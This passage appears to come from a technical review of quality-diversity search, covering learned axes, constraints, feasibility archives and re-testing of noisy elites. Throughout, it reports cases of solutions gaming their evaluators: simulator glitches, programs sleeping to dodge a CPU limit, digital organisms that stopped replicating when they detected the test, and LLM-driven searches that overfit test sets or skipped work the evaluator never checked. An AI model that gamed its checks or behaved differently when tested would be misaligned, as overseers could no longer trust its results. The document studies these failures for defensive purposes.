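For their third task, Ding and colleagues searched for varied images from Stable Diffusion, an image generator. This task has no true axes. They drew 10,000 similarity judgments from DreamSim, a model trained on 20,000 image triplets labelled by people. They scored each image with CLIP, a network that measures how well an image matches a caption. The comparison method generated random images and kept those with the highest CLIP scores.

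Over 100 simple prompts, QDHF had a slightly higher average CLIP score, 68.5 against 67.6, and a larger average distance between images, 0.52 against 0.41. That distance was also measured with DreamSim, which gives QDHF an advantage. The user study is better evidence. Fifty people per prompt compared the two sets without knowing which method had made them. They found QDHF's set more diverse in 67% of comparisons and the other set more diverse in 25%, and preferred QDHF's set by 58% to 32%. On another 100 prompts that combined two objects, such as "a brown car and a red clock", they judged QDHF more accurate by 53% to 41%.

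For images of a city centre, QDHF produced day and night scenes but little obvious variety within them, probably because DreamSim, the stand-in for human judges, did not generalise well to cityscapes. More human labels for cityscapes might fix this, but someone would first have to notice the problem.

Anne, Syrkis and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Coevolutionary Illumination with Generational Adversarial MAP-Elites*, use CLIP instead of human similarity judgments to describe solutions. Their algorithm, GAME, evolves two opposing sides in turn, such as two armies or two wrestling robots. It records each contest on video, passes a few frames through CLIP and joins the outputs into a descriptor of 2,560 numbers. A grid with that many axes would have too many cells, so GAME fixes the number of cells and moves them as the search proceeds. A new solution starts a new cell if it is further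 from every existing cell centre than the two closest centres are from each other. GAME then removes one of those two centres.

In a battle game, Anne and colleagues compared the visual descriptor with two alternatives: the positions of all units at four moments, and a hand-written pair of axes (average remaining health and battle length). The visual version covered more behaviours and had a higher QD-score, but Anne and colleagues computed both measures on a two-dimensional projection of the visual descriptor itself. This favours the visual version, and the projection captured only 32% of the descriptor's variation. The visual version also beat both alternatives in a fairer test, a tournament between the ten best solutions from each side of each run, although each version had only three runs.

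*Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* uses a language model to place texts along named axes, and compares the model's judgments with people's on 140 texts, each rated independently by two of six annotators. The model agreed with an individual annotator about a text's category 73% of the time, the same rate at which two annotators agreed with each other. When both annotators gave the same label, the model matched it 82% of the time, and 95% of the time if that label was not "neutral".

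The model's quality ratings generally rose with the annotators' ratings, but the correlation disappeared for texts that the model scored between 0.995 and 1. A long search pushes its elites into that range. The researchers suspected that some texts were exploits, with phrasings that the model scored highly but people didn't like.

They saw a clearer case when they replaced the language model's answers with distances in a text embedding, which then supplied both the score and the descriptor. The highest-scoring opinion pieces turned into near copies of the query that defined the topic, "An opinion piece about eating vegetables and plant-based foods". Across four set-ups, people rated these elites between 1.3 and 2.3 out of 5 on average, against 1.7 to 4.3 for elites scored by the language model. Each average covers only five texts, but the language model's elites were rated higher in all four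 set-ups. The search exploited the score, so an embedding that measured only the axes might not have failed in the same way.

Naming the axes can also distort the solutions. When the axis was whether a spy or a politician was the hero, many stories focused on the hero and neglected the interaction between the two characters. A person comparing whole stories might have noticed this even if no one had listed interaction as a feature.

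### Exploits that judges overlook

Ding et al., Wang et al. and Anne et al. did not count exploits in their archives. The simulated judges could not have tested the idea, because they answered from the same measurements that defined the true axes. A program that compares foot contact would group the elbow-walking robot with any other robot that registered zero foot contact, but a person watching would see that it was walking on its elbows. To test the idea directly, researchers could plant a known bug in a simulator, collect similarity judgments from people, and count the cells held by intended solutions under learned and hand-written axes.

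Even without such a test, we can work out when learned axes would help. An intended solution stays in the archive if it outscores every exploit in its cell, so learned axes help only if they move a higher-scoring exploit to a different cell. For that to happen, the judges first have to see the difference between the two. Anyone would separate Sims's toppling towers from walkers, because they look nothing alike. The foot-force glitch, however, might pass for an energetic hop on video. The judges would then call it similar to the real hop, and the embedding would put the two together. Showing a plot of the forces beside the video would help, but the designer would already have to suspect that force matters.

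The recorded features must also contain the difference between two solutions, because solutions with identical features get identical coordinates however the judges answer. If the features are only the times at which each foot touches the ground, judgments about force cannot separate the glitch from the hop. GAME has a similar limit because it samples few moments of each match. Its wrestling matches last 200 steps and its descriptor uses five frames, about one every 40 steps. A collision bug that acts for ten steps could fall between two frames, and the descriptor would then show only that the robot was suddenly closer to the centre of the arena. Anne and colleagues acknowledge that visual behaviour may not capture every kind of novelty.

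The axes can capture only some of the visible differences between solutions. With the prompt "an image of a bear in a national park", QDHF's two axes roughly reflected the size of the objects and the type of landscape. A bear with five legs would probably share a cell with a normal bear of the same size in the same landscape, and would displace it if CLIP gave it a higher score. In this task QDHF also computed the axes from CLIP features, so an oddity that CLIP doesn't detect might affect neither the image's score nor its position on the axes.

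Rare exploits are also hard to learn from, because a comparison helps the embedding separate exploits from intended solutions only when exactly one of the two options is an exploit. If exploits make up a share p of the archive and the program picks solutions at random, the probability of this is 2p(1 − p), or about 20 comparisons in 1,000 when p = 1%. By the time exploits are common enough to appear often, they may already have displaced many intended solutions. QDHF also collects its last judgments halfway through the search, so no judge sees an exploit that emerges in the second half. Collecting judgments more often and choosing unusual, high-scoring solutions for comparison would reduce both problems.

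The embedding is part of the evaluator, and a search can exploit its errors. Suppose training produces the axis 0.9 × step length + 0.1 × body sway, because the judged robots swayed by at most 2 units and the second term had little effect. A robot with a step length of 2 and a sway of 1 gets the value 1.9, and so does a robot with a step length of 1 and a sway of 10. The second robot fills a long-step cell without taking long steps, even with a poor score if the cell is empty. Further judgments could correct the weights, but re-sorting the archive may then move an intended solution from a cell of its own into one with a higher-scoring exploit, which would replace it.

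*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) addresses part of this problem in language models by giving credit for diversity only to answers above a quality threshold, which is set separately for each prompt. It warns that a model rewarded for diversity alone can produce irrelevant, malformed or superficially different answers. An archive could apply the same rule by refusing new cells to solutions below a minimum score. The swaying robot would have to perform reasonably well to enter, but a high-scoring exploit would still be admitted.

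## Excluding unwanted solutions with constraints and feasibility archives

A constraint is a test that a solution must pass regardless of its score. A constraint can exclude a high-scoring exploit only if it measures something other than the score.

For the simulated walking robot, the designer could replace the force axis with a constraint that the peak force on any foot stay below five times the robot's weight. The glitch then fails the constraint in all five cells and the gaits fill them again, whereas the force axis left half of the cells to glitches. An intended solution then has to outscore only the exploits in its cell that also meet the constraint. But it has to meet the constraint too, and a limit of twice the robot's weight might exclude some real gaits.

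A solution is feasible if it passes every constraint. A designer can reject infeasible solutions, lower their scores, repair them or keep them in a separate population.

### Rejection, penalties and repair

Rejection adds one step to MAP-Elites, in which the algorithm discards any evaluated candidate that violates a constraint. Infeasible solutions therefore never hold a cell or become parents. Rejection works badly when few candidates are feasible, because the archive stays empty and the search can only sample at random. In *On a Feasible–Infeasible Two-Population (FI-2Pop) Genetic Algorithm for Constrained Optimization*, Kimbrough, Lu and colleagues (2008) mention a problem on which their own search needed more than 2,500 generations to find its first feasible solution.

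A penalty lets infeasible solutions compete at a reduced score:

W(x) = f(x) − λ·v(x),

where v(x) is the amount by which x breaks the constraints and λ sets the severity. Take the cell where the trot scores 34. Suppose a glitch there moves at 50 centimetres a second with a force of 21 times the robot's weight, which is 16 over the limit. With λ = 0.5 its penalised score is 42, which still beats the trot. With λ = 2 it falls to 18 and the trot wins. But a milder glitch that moves at 44 and exceeds the limit by only 2 would score 40 under the same penalty and take the cell. Stopping it requires λ above 5. If it exceeded the limit by only 0.1, λ would have to be above 100.

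Kimbrough and colleagues point out that nobody can derive the right penalty from first principles. A very high penalty amounts to rejecting infeasible solutions, and a very low one fills the population with infeasible solutions that score well. *Solving Highly Constrained Multi-Objective Decision Problems with the IMAP-IGS Preference-Guided Metaheuristic Framework* (2026) sharply lowers a solution's score as soon as it breaks any constraint, so that even a slightly infeasible solution ranks below every feasible one. In MAP-Elites, this penalty would stop infeasible solutions from replacing feasible elites, but they could still fill empty cells and raise the recorded coverage.

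Repair changes an infeasible solution until it meets the constraints. *Evolutionary Level Repair* (2025) tested this on video-game levels. Hill climbing, an evolution strategy and MAP-Elites each repaired every level, while random search succeeded only 26% of the time. Most of the repairs added ladders, which allow movement in all four directions, so players would cross the repaired levels in similar ways. An archive built for variety may lose some of it when many levels receive the same easy repair. *Enhancements to Constrained Novelty Search* adds that a repair procedure can be hard to define and that results depend heavily on the definition.

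Repair suits faults that are visible in the solution itself. *Chance-Constrained Bi-Objective Evolutionary Optimization for the Open-Pit Mining Operational Planning Problem* (2026) assigns shovels and trucks to parts of a mine. Its algorithm repairs a plan that pairs a shovel with an incompatible site or exceeds the trucks' available time, but it penalises violations of the chance constraints, which require a condition to hold with at least a chosen probability. The walking robot would also need both methods. A program can delete a surplus leg before the simulation starts, but no obvious edit would fix a gait that presses too hard on the floor.

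### Two populations with different rules

FI-2Pop, the feasible-infeasible two-population algorithm, keeps feasible and infeasible solutions in separate populations. It selects feasible parents by score alone and infeasible parents only by how little they break the constraints. Parents breed within their own population. The algorithm tests each offspring for feasibility and places it in the matching population, so infeasible parents can have feasible offspring and vice versa.

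Kimbrough and colleagues followed one run in detail, on a test problem with three continuous variables, four binary ones and a known optimum of 4.5796, where lower is better. Each population held 50 solutions. The run came within about half a percent of the optimum by generation 136 and had practically reached it by generation 5,000. Infeasible parents produced about three feasible offspring per generation throughout. The average violation in the infeasible population was 0.28 over the first hundred generations and 0.013 over the last hundred, so its members had gathered just outside the feasible region.

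The run also shows how infeasible solutions can preserve values that the optimum needs. The optimum sets the binary variables to 1, 1, 0, 1. This combination first appeared among the feasible solutions in generation 20 and then vanished. It reappeared among the infeasible solutions in generation 26 and remained there for most of the run. Kimbrough and colleagues call the run typical, but it covers a single problem and used as many evaluations as an ordinary algorithm would in 10,000 generations.

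### Constrained MAP-Elites

*Talakat* (Khalifa, Lee and colleagues, 2018) combined FI-2Pop with MAP-Elites by giving every cell a feasible and an infeasible population. A mutation can move a solution to another cell by changing its descriptor, or to the other population by changing whether it satisfies the constraints.

The invented example below follows one cell of the walking robot's archive, where the feet spend 40–60% of the time on the ground. The force limit is again five times the robot's weight. The algorithm ranks feasible solutions by speed and infeasible ones by how little they exceed the limit. The cell has room for three solutions in total, and when it overflows, the algorithm removes the worst infeasible one first. Khalifa and colleagues used the same order of removal, with room for 50.

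| Arrival | Speed (cm/s) | Peak force (× weight) | Outcome | Feasible, best first | Infeasible, best first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P, random: glitch | 50 | 21 | fails by 16 | none | P |
| Q, random: stumbling trot | 8 | 9 | fails by 4 | none | Q, P |
| R, mutant of Q: slow trot | 15 | 4.5 | passes | R | Q, P |
| S, mutant of P: milder glitch | 44 | 7 | fails by 2, P removed | R | S, Q |
| T, mutant of R: good trot | 34 | 2.8 | passes, Q removed | T, R | S |
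| U, mutant of S: gentle glitch | 42 | 4.8 | passes, S removed | U, T, R | none |

Rejection would have discarded the stumbling trot Q, which led to R and T, and the glitch P, which led to U. The ranking of infeasible solutions does not distinguish between these two lines of descent. It even places the glitch S above Q, because S is closer to the limit. The gentle glitch U now leads the cell, and two more mutants of U, at 41 and 40 centimetres a second, would push out R and then T.

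FI-MAP-Elites keeps two archives, one for feasible solutions and one for infeasible ones, and alternates between them when picking parents. The infeasible archive may have its own axes, according to *Controllable Exploration of a Design Space via Interactive Quality Diversity* (2023). In *Procedural Content Generation through Quality Diversity*, Gravina, Khalifa and colleagues describe a two-population version of novelty search in which infeasible solutions can compete on novelty instead of on how close they are to being feasible.

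Fioravanzo and Iacca (2019), in *Evaluating MAP-Elites on Constrained Optimization Problems*, used the constraints as the archive's axes. Each axis had five intervals, from no violation to a violation above 1, so the archive recorded the best score found at each level of violation. They tested 18 standard problems with up to four constraints each. Their basic version couldn't compete with the best specialised methods on some problems, and it did worst with equality constraints. Such an archive can still help a designer who suspects exploits, because a score that jumps as soon as solutions break one constraint indicates that this constraint is preventing exploits. It offers little variety among feasible solutions, since they all share a single cell. A designer who wants several gaits would also have to add axes for behaviour.

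### Game levels and spaceships

Khalifa and colleagues generated levels for "bullet hell" games, in which the player dodges many projectiles. Each level was a script that set up spawners, invisible objects that release bullets or more spawners. Their first attempt used ordinary MAP-Elites and failed because some scripts created millions of spawners in a fraction of a second, which made the search extremely slow.

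A level's score was based on how long an automated player survived in it. A level with no bullets would get a perfect score, so one constraint required at least ten bullets on screen for more than half of the frames. A second capped the number of spawners. The archive's three axes were the unpredictability of the player's moves, how often bullets came near the player, and how much of the screen the bullets covered. Each axis had 11 values, giving 1,331 cells. Infeasible levels were ranked by the player's survival multiplied by the share of frames with bullets. This differs from FI-2Pop because survival still counts and a level with too many spawners gets no direct credit for reducing them.

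Khalifa and colleagues ran nine 24-hour searches, one for each combination of low, medium and high reaction speed and planning time in the automated player. The number of levels that the player could survive to the end rose during the searches, but the search with medium settings for both found far fewer, for reasons they couldn't identify. Searches using players with faster reactions produced survivable levels that required more changes of movement. Planning time made no visible difference to any of the three axes, and screen coverage was a poor measure of difficulty.

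A level can easily satisfy the bullet constraint without being interesting. For example, it could keep ten bullets drifting in a far corner for 51% of the time without threatening the player. The archive's axes limit the damage because such a level would land in the cells for low risk and little movement, where it would not compete with harder levels.

Gallotta, Arulkumaran and Soros (2022), in *Surrogate Infeasible Fitness Acquirement FI-2Pop for Procedural Content Generation*, applied Constrained MAP-Elites to spaceships for the game *Space Engineers*. A ship had to contain every required part, such as a cockpit and thrusters, and no two blocks could overlap. The score measured how closely a ship's proportions matched those of player-built ships. Gallotta and colleagues also used a neural network to choose infeasible parents. It predicted the scores of a parent's feasible offspring, weighted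 by the chance of having any, and the algorithm used this prediction instead of the number of broken constraints.

They compared the versions over 20 random seeds, on a grid of 1,024 cells of which at most half could be filled.

| Version | Best score | Average score | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Constrained MAP-Elites | 2.58 | 1.29 | 6.2% |
| With predicted offspring scores | 2.59 | 1.30 | 5.8% |
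| With predicted offspring scores, and parents from the highest-scoring cells | 2.80 | 1.88 | 4.3% |

The prediction alone made almost no difference. Scores rose only when the algorithm also favoured the highest-scoring cells, which reduced coverage by about a third. Since Gallotta and colleagues report no run that favoured those cells while still counting broken constraints, the prediction may have contributed nothing to the gain. It could also be harmful when the aim is to exclude exploits. In the walking-robot cell, the glitch's descendants pass the constraints at 42 centimetres a second and the stumbling trot's first feasible offspring at only 15, so the network would learn to rate glitches as better parents.

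Low coverage in a constrained archive can reflect cells that are impossible to fill rather than a failed search. *Intentional Computational Level Design* (2019) used Constrained MAP-Elites to make short scenes for *Super Mario Bros*. Eight yes-or-no axes recorded which game mechanics a scene required, giving 256 cells. Gravina and colleagues report that the search filled about 100 of them on average. Many of the others may be impossible since, for example, Mario cannot kill an enemy without at least jumping.

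Sfikas, Liapis and Yannakakis (2025), in *Diverse Level Generation via Machine Learning of Quality Diversity*, build large sets of strategy-game maps under strict constraints, then train Transformer models, the type of neural network behind language models, to reproduce the maps' quality and variety. If an exploit passed the constraints, a model trained on these maps could learn to produce more like it.

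### When failed solutions are worth keeping

The main argument for keeping infeasible solutions is that some are one step from a good solution. *REFINE* (2026) makes this case for written strategies that sort security alerts. These strategies must catch every real threat, and one that catches 87.5% of them may be a single rule away from passing. Improvement is not gradual, because the next edit may either bring the strategy to 100% or drop it to 75%. A method that treats all failures alike discards near misses along with hopeless strategies.

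Solutions that narrowly miss feasibility can also be the most tempting exploits. In generation 236 of the run that Kimbrough and colleagues followed, an infeasible solution scored 4.470, which is better than any feasible solution can score, and broke only one constraint, by about 5%. They regard this as useful information because the decision maker might find it worthwhile to relax the constraint. But if the constraint was there to exclude an exploit, relaxing it would let the exploit in.

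Some algorithms deliberately collect infeasible solutions that score well. *Decoupling Constraints from Two Directions for Evolutionary Constrained Multi-objective Optimization* (2025) maintains an archive of infeasible solutions and first selects candidates that outperform the main population on the objectives. This makes sense when the best feasible solutions lie just inside the constraint boundary. If the score is flawed, however, the same filter would collect exploits, and the algorithm would breed from them.

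Whether to keep failures therefore depends on what the constraint is for. A spaceship without a cockpit is unfinished, and adding one brings it closer to what the designer wants. A glitch that barely exceeds the force limit is no closer to walking than one that far exceeds it. The designer could keep incomplete ships as parents but reject robots that break the force limit, unless hardly any robots pass at first. Neither Khalifa and colleagues nor Gallotta and colleagues report how many of their feasible elites had infeasible ancestors, so we can't tell from their results how much the failures helped. Kimbrough and colleagues suggest that rejection may do better when the best solutions lie well inside the feasible region and slightly worse ones lie near its boundary.

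A search can also learn from failed solutions without using them as parents. In *CoEvoP&R* (2026), a language model writes scoring formulas for arranging components on a chip. Formulas that pass go into a MAP-Elites grid, while those that fail go into a "negative memory" with the reason they failed. Later prompts draw on this memory so that the model avoids repeating invalid ideas. The method needs a generator that can use written reasons, so it would not work with random mutation.

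### Exploits that pass the test

All of these methods assume that someone has described what to exclude. Krcah rewrote his jumping score to exclude static towers, and it did, but it did not exclude the somersaulting poles. Genuine jumpers had cleared about 7 centimetres, so a pole only slightly longer than 70 centimetres could score ten times as much by swinging its foot into the air.

Further constraints would have had weaknesses too. If Krcah had capped body height at 15 centimetres, a pole that tall could still have somersaulted and lifted its foot about twice as high as the earlier creatures jumped. Requiring the body to stay upright would have stopped the somersault, but it would also have excluded any real jumper that tumbled in the air.

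In another case that Lehman and colleagues collected, William Punch worked with physicists to find low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, hoping for a new structure resembling a buckyball, a hollow cage of carbon. The physicists supplied a well-tested model of the forces between atoms, and the search minimised the model's calculated energy. The search put all the atoms at the same point. The physicists changed the model to prevent this, but the next search found another very low-energy arrangement that broke a different physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

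The ban on overlapping atoms worked, as the ban on overlapping blocks had for the spaceships, but it did not prevent the second violation, which nobody had thought to forbid. Before each new constraint of this kind can be added, someone has to examine the latest results and recognise what is wrong with them. An archive can make that easier by showing many results at once. A search for lens designs was also missing a constraint, and its winning design met every formal requirement but contained a lens more than 20 metres thick.

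Solutions can also pass a test by exploiting how it measures them. One experiment with GenProg, a program-repair system, limited the processor time each candidate program could use, to prevent runaway computation. GenProg produced programs that slept forever, and because they used no processor time while asleep, they never reached the limit.

Charles Ofria had a similar problem with a rejection rule. He was studying self-copying computer programs and wanted to stop mutations from speeding up their replication. His system tested each mutant in a separate environment and eliminated it if it replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates held steady for a while and then began to rise. The test always used the same inputs, and the programs had evolved to stop replicating when they received them.

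Ofria then gave the test the same random inputs as the normal environment. Some programs now performed, only part of the time, the tasks that sped up their replication. A program that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and could then replicate faster in the normal environment. Ofria finally solved the problem by dropping the separate test and tracking replication rates along each line of descent, removing any program as soon as it would have outpaced its ancestors.

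## Re-testing elites that may owe their place to luck

Axes and constraints both depend on measurements that can vary between trials. A walking robot may travel further in one trial than the next because its joints start at slightly different angles. MAP-Elites tests each candidate only once, so a mediocre solution that has one very good trial can become a lucky elite.

### How much luck adds to a score

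Take ten gaits that all average 34 centimetres a second, and add normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 3 to each measurement. The highest of the ten measurements will average about 38.6. For n equally good candidates, the expected best score is

E[best] = μ + κₙ·σ,

where μ is the true score, σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and κₙ is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. The value of κₙ is 1.54 for 10 draws, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. The best of 100 such gaits would therefore record about 41.5.

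A better gait, with a true average of 36, then has only about a 3% chance of beating 41.5 in a single trial. Flageat, Huber and colleagues point out in *Extract-QD Framework* (2025) that only an even luckier candidate can displace a lucky elite, so the recorded scores become less and less realistic.

Real candidates differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is genuine. If true scores have standard deviation s and the noise has standard deviation e, the genuine share is s²/(s² + e²). If both are 3, the best of ten candidates leads the average by about 6.5, and half of that lead is luck.

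Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured this effect in language models that rewrite their own instructions. Their loops have no archive but, like a single archive cell, keep a rewrite only if it scores higher, in this case on a small test set. With 16 test questions, the final score exceeded accuracy on 600 unseen questions by 13 to 20 percentage points. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

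Unreliable solutions benefit most from luck. If a steady gait averages 34 with a standard deviation of 1 and a brittle one averages 30 with a standard deviation of 8, then after 100 trials of each, the steady gait's best result will be about 36.5 and the brittle one's about 50. MAP-Elites also tests many near-copies of its elites, which gives a brittle design repeated chances at a lucky score. In one walking task in *Uncertain Quality-Diversity*, a version that only generated random candidates found better solutions than MAP-Elites, as measured by re-testing.

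### Solutions in the wrong cell

Noise affects the descriptor as well as the score. If a faulty sensor registers a four-legged gait as three-legged, that gait may take the three-legged cell and keep it, because no real three-legged gait is as fast.

When a 100 by 100 grid covers a unit square, each cell is 0.01 wide. If the descriptor noise has a standard deviation of 0.01, even a solution whose true descriptor is at the centre of a cell lands in that cell only about 15% of the time. On a 20 by 20 grid, a solution at the centre of a cell would land in that cell about 98% of the time.

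In *Fast and stable MAP-Elites in noisy domains using deep grids*, Flageat and Cully (2020) re-tested the elites of plain MAP-Elites on a mathematical benchmark, a simulated robot arm and a simulated six-legged robot, with about 10,000 cells each. Evaluating each elite 50 more times showed that fewer than 20% belonged in the cells they occupied.

An unstable solution can also fill several cells. If a robot finishes in a different place each time, its near-copies enter cells all over the archive. On re-testing, their average positions may fall in the same few cells, in which case much of the apparent diversity disappears.

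### Rebuilding the archive

Researchers measure the damage by building a corrected archive. They evaluate each elite many more times, take the average or median of its scores and descriptors, and add it to an empty archive under the usual replacement rule. Elites that turn out to share a cell compete again, and the cells they leave may stay empty. The QD-score loss is then

loss = (reported QD-score − corrected QD-score) / reported QD-score.

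Early studies used 50 re-evaluations per elite. To check this number, *Uncertain Quality-Diversity* treated the result of 16,384 evaluations as the true value and measured how far the results of smaller samples were from it. The error levelled off at about 512 evaluations, and later work by the same group adopted 512 as its standard. For an archive of 1,024 elites, that is about 524,000 evaluations, although researchers don't include these when they count the evaluations used by the search.

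The choice between median and average made little difference in that check, but it can matter for individual solutions. A robot that runs at 50 centimetres a second in 70% of trials and falls at once in the rest has an average speed of 35 but a median of 50, which does not reflect the falls at all. Neither summary works well for a descriptor that switches between two values. A robot that goes left in half its trials and right in the other half may end up in a cell for going straight ahead, which it never does.

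In *Quality Diversity for Robot Learning* (2024), Batra, Tjanaka and colleagues used 50 re-evaluations to compare archives of four-legged robots in a simulated maze. Each archive cell stood for a place to reach. The best archive, from a MAP-Elites variant called DCG-ME, had a corrected coverage of 45.8%, and its robots finished on average 5.98 units from their targets. A single controller guided by a route planner covered 54.3% of the cells, with an average error of 0.52. Batra and colleagues report only corrected figures, so their results don't show how much of each archive was due to luck.

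Re-testing elites at the end of a run cannot recover solutions that the search has already discarded. If a stumbling gait scored well by luck and replaced a good trot halfway through the run, re-testing will reveal the mistake but won't restore the trot.

### What re-testing does to exploits

Re-testing can remove only the exploits that work unreliably, because it does not repair a flawed score or evaluator. The invented solutions below could all land in the same cell of the walking robot's archive.

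| Solution | Highest speed in one trial (cm/s) | Average over many trials (cm/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Trot | 37 | 34 |
| Stumble that works in one trial in four and otherwise falls at once | 44 | 11 |
| Glitch that works in one trial in ten and otherwise moves at 5 | 50 | 9.5 |
| Glitch that works every time | 49 | 49 |

Plain MAP-Elites would probably end up with one of the glitches. Re-testing removes the stumble and the unreliable glitch, but the reliable glitch then wins the cell. The trot wins only if there is no reliable exploit. The condition for an intended solution to survive is still I(c) > E(c), but with average scores instead of recorded ones.

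*Evolution or Illusion?* (2026) compares evolutionary searches run by language models. In one task, which was to write a program that schedules database transactions, a high score could come from luck or from an exploit. The evaluator drew a new random workload each time, so the researchers re-evaluated the best program from each run to avoid relying on a single lucky draw. But the evaluator did not check that a schedule covered the whole workload, so a program could still score well by leaving transactions out.

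A small QD-score loss is therefore not evidence that an archive is free of exploits. In the earlier example where glitches filled all five cells, the reported QD-score was 233. If those glitches work every time, the corrected score is also 233 and the loss is zero, but the archive contains no usable gait.

Re-testing also needs new seeds, starting positions or questions, because a lucky elite can score well again if the same trials are repeated. Hu and Tang's loops used the same 16 test questions throughout, so an instruction that happened to suit those questions would have scored well on them again. A simulator that always starts from the same random seed has the same problem.

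### Re-testing during the search

Re-testing during the search helps keep good solutions from being replaced by lucky ones, but leaves fewer evaluations for new candidates. The table shows how several methods divide a budget of 1,024 evaluations per generation for an archive of 256 cells, using the settings in *Extract-QD Framework*.

| Method | Use of 1,024 evaluations | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
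| Plain MAP-Elites | all on new candidates, one trial each | keeps lucky elites |
| Fixed re-sampling | 32 new candidates, 32 trials each | explores little |
| Adaptive sampling | varies, with most trials for promising solutions | hard to run in parallel |
| Deep-Grid | all on new candidates, one trial each | struggles when descriptor noise is large |
| Archive-sampling | 512 on re-tests, 512 on new candidates | cost grows with the archive |
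| Extract-ME | 256 on re-tests, 768 on new candidates | stored solutions may wait several generations for a re-test |

Fixed re-sampling tests every candidate N times and uses its average score. This divides the standard deviation of the noise by √N, so halving the noise takes four times as many trials. *Feedback Over Form* (2026) recommends three to five trials per candidate for evolving language-model pipelines that write code. In its experiments, averaging five runs lowered the main scores by 5–7%, and the best pipeline after re-testing did not come from the search with the highest recorded score.

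Fixed re-sampling can also block progress. A robot that is only beginning to walk will fall in most trials, but its descendants may walk well. Its poor average can keep it out of the archive, whereas a single lucky trial would have let it in and made it a parent. *Uncertain Quality-Diversity* suggests that this is why fixed re-sampling found fewer kinds of solution on the paper's harder tasks.

Justesen, Risi and Mouret introduced adaptive sampling to QD in 2019. A challenger can replace an elite only if it still scores higher after as many trials as the elite has had, and the search drops weak challengers early. Each failed challenge gives the elite another trial. If those trials show that the elite belongs in a different cell, it moves there and a reserve solution fills its old cell.

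Flageat and Cully tested adaptive sampling with and without this last step. Without it, the method did worse than plain MAP-Elites, because strong solutions stayed in the wrong cells and their well-tested scores kept out the solutions that belonged there. With it, the method did about as well as testing every candidate 50 times, and reached that level sooner. But each trial depends on the result of the one before, so the method gains little from hardware that can run thousands of simulations at once.

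Deep-Grid avoids re-tests by treating similar solutions as repeated trials of each other. When a gait belongs in a cell, its offspring tend to land there too and the cell gradually fills with its relatives, whereas the offspring of a misplaced gait mostly land elsewhere. In Flageat and Cully's experiments, with 20 million evaluations per run (5 million for the six-legged robot), Deep-Grid got the descriptor wrong in only about 20% of cells.

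That result was partly due to how they measured it. They described each Deep-Grid cell by averaging many of its solutions, and the average can fall inside the cell even if none of those solutions belongs there. A designer usually needs one solution that works. *Uncertain Quality-Diversity* later repeated its own comparison using only the best solution from each cell. Deep-Grid's scores fell slightly, but the overall conclusions didn't change.

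*Uncertain Quality-Diversity* introduced Archive-sampling, which re-tests all stored solutions once per generation, updates their averages and re-sorts the archive. A new solution with one lucky trial can still displace one that has had a hundred trials, at least until the next re-test. A second version, Parallel-Adaptive-sampling, gives new solutions as many trials as the median stored solution has had.

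Across 1,120 runs on four simulated tasks, Deep-Grid had the best combination of quality and speed on three. The two versions of archive-sampling clearly did best on the hardest task, controlling a four-legged robot called Ant with a neural network.

Extract-ME, the algorithm presented in *Extract-QD Framework*, needs fewer evaluations than archive-sampling because it re-tests only some of the stored solutions.

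1. Spend 75% of the evaluations on new candidates.
2. Spend the other 25% on stored solutions, favouring those ranked highest in their cells. Remove each chosen solution from its cell before testing it.
3. Add the new results to that solution's record and recompute its average score and descriptor.
4. Add new and re-tested solutions to the archive under the same rules, keeping up to eight per cell. Only the top one appears in the final archive.

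With 1,024 evaluations per generation, archive-sampling could not run on the two tasks with 1,024 cells, because one round of re-tests would have exceeded the budget. Extract-ME matched the best method on each task and beat every other method on Ant. Flageat and colleagues added the same re-testing to PGA-MAP-Elites, a variant that uses reinforcement learning to improve candidates. The re-testing raised the corrected QD-score on all three tasks they tried, without extra evaluations. *Parameter-Efficient Neuroevolution for Diverse LLM Generation* (2026) later used similar re-tests in a search for prompts that make a language model produce varied text.

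### Making elites more reliable after the run

*Don't Bet on Luck Alone* (Grillotti, Flageat and colleagues, 2023) describes ARIA, which changes an unreliable elite until it behaves consistently. ARIA runs on an archive that another algorithm has produced. It first tests each solution thousands of times to find the cell where it belongs on average. It then makes many slightly altered copies and tests each one. Copies that land in the cell rank first, ordered by score, followed by those that miss, ordered by how close they came to the cell's centre. ARIA moves the solution towards the better copies and repeats the process up to 100 times. It then fills each empty cell by starting from a solution in a neighbouring cell.

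The table gives median corrected QD-scores on a grid of 1,024 cells, with each elite's score scaled between 0 and 1. The first two methods had the same evaluation limits as ARIA, which were 430 million for the arm and Ant and 230 million for Walker, a two-legged robot.

| Method | Arm | Ant | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain MAP-Elites | 506 | 118 | 67 |
| Fixed re-sampling, 32 trials | 534 | 307 | 169 |
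| ARIA, starting from a MAP-Elites archive | 722 | 766 | 81 |
| ARIA, starting from one optimised controller | 587 | 581 | 248 |

The best method on every task was a version of ARIA, but not always the same version. On Walker, starting ARIA from a MAP-Elites archive did worse than fixed re-sampling, probably because that archive contained few good walkers. ARIA also takes a lot of computation. It uses about 410,000 evaluations per cell on the arm and Ant, and a run on Walker took 18.5 hours on one graphics processor.

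Grillotti and colleagues did not test ARIA on exploits, and its ranking could make them worse. A glitch that works in one trial in ten would fail most re-tests, but ARIA might turn it into one that works every time. ARIA could then spread the glitch as it fills neighbouring empty cells.

### Fast and brittle, or slow and steady

Some solutions are fast because they take risks, so a designer may have to choose between speed and reliability. Flageat, Janmohamed and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Performance-Reproducibility Trade-off in Quality-Diversity*, let the designer state this preference with two numbers: the loss of score δ_f that is acceptable in return for a gain in reproducibility δ_r. They measure reproducibility by how little a solution's descriptor varies between trials. A new solution replaces an elite if any of these conditions holds:

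- its score is higher by at least δ_f
- its score and its reproducibility are both at least as high
- its score is lower by at most δ_f, and its reproducibility is higher by at least δ_r

Suppose the elite runs at 34 centimetres a second and its descriptor has a standard deviation of 0.10. With δ_f = 5 and δ_r = 0.05, a gait at 30 with a standard deviation of 0.04 replaces it, because it is 4 slower and 0.06 steadier. An equally steady gait at 28 does not, because it is 6 slower, which exceeds δ_f. Designers who cannot set these numbers in advance can use another of the paper's algorithms, which keeps several compromises in each cell so that they can choose after the run.

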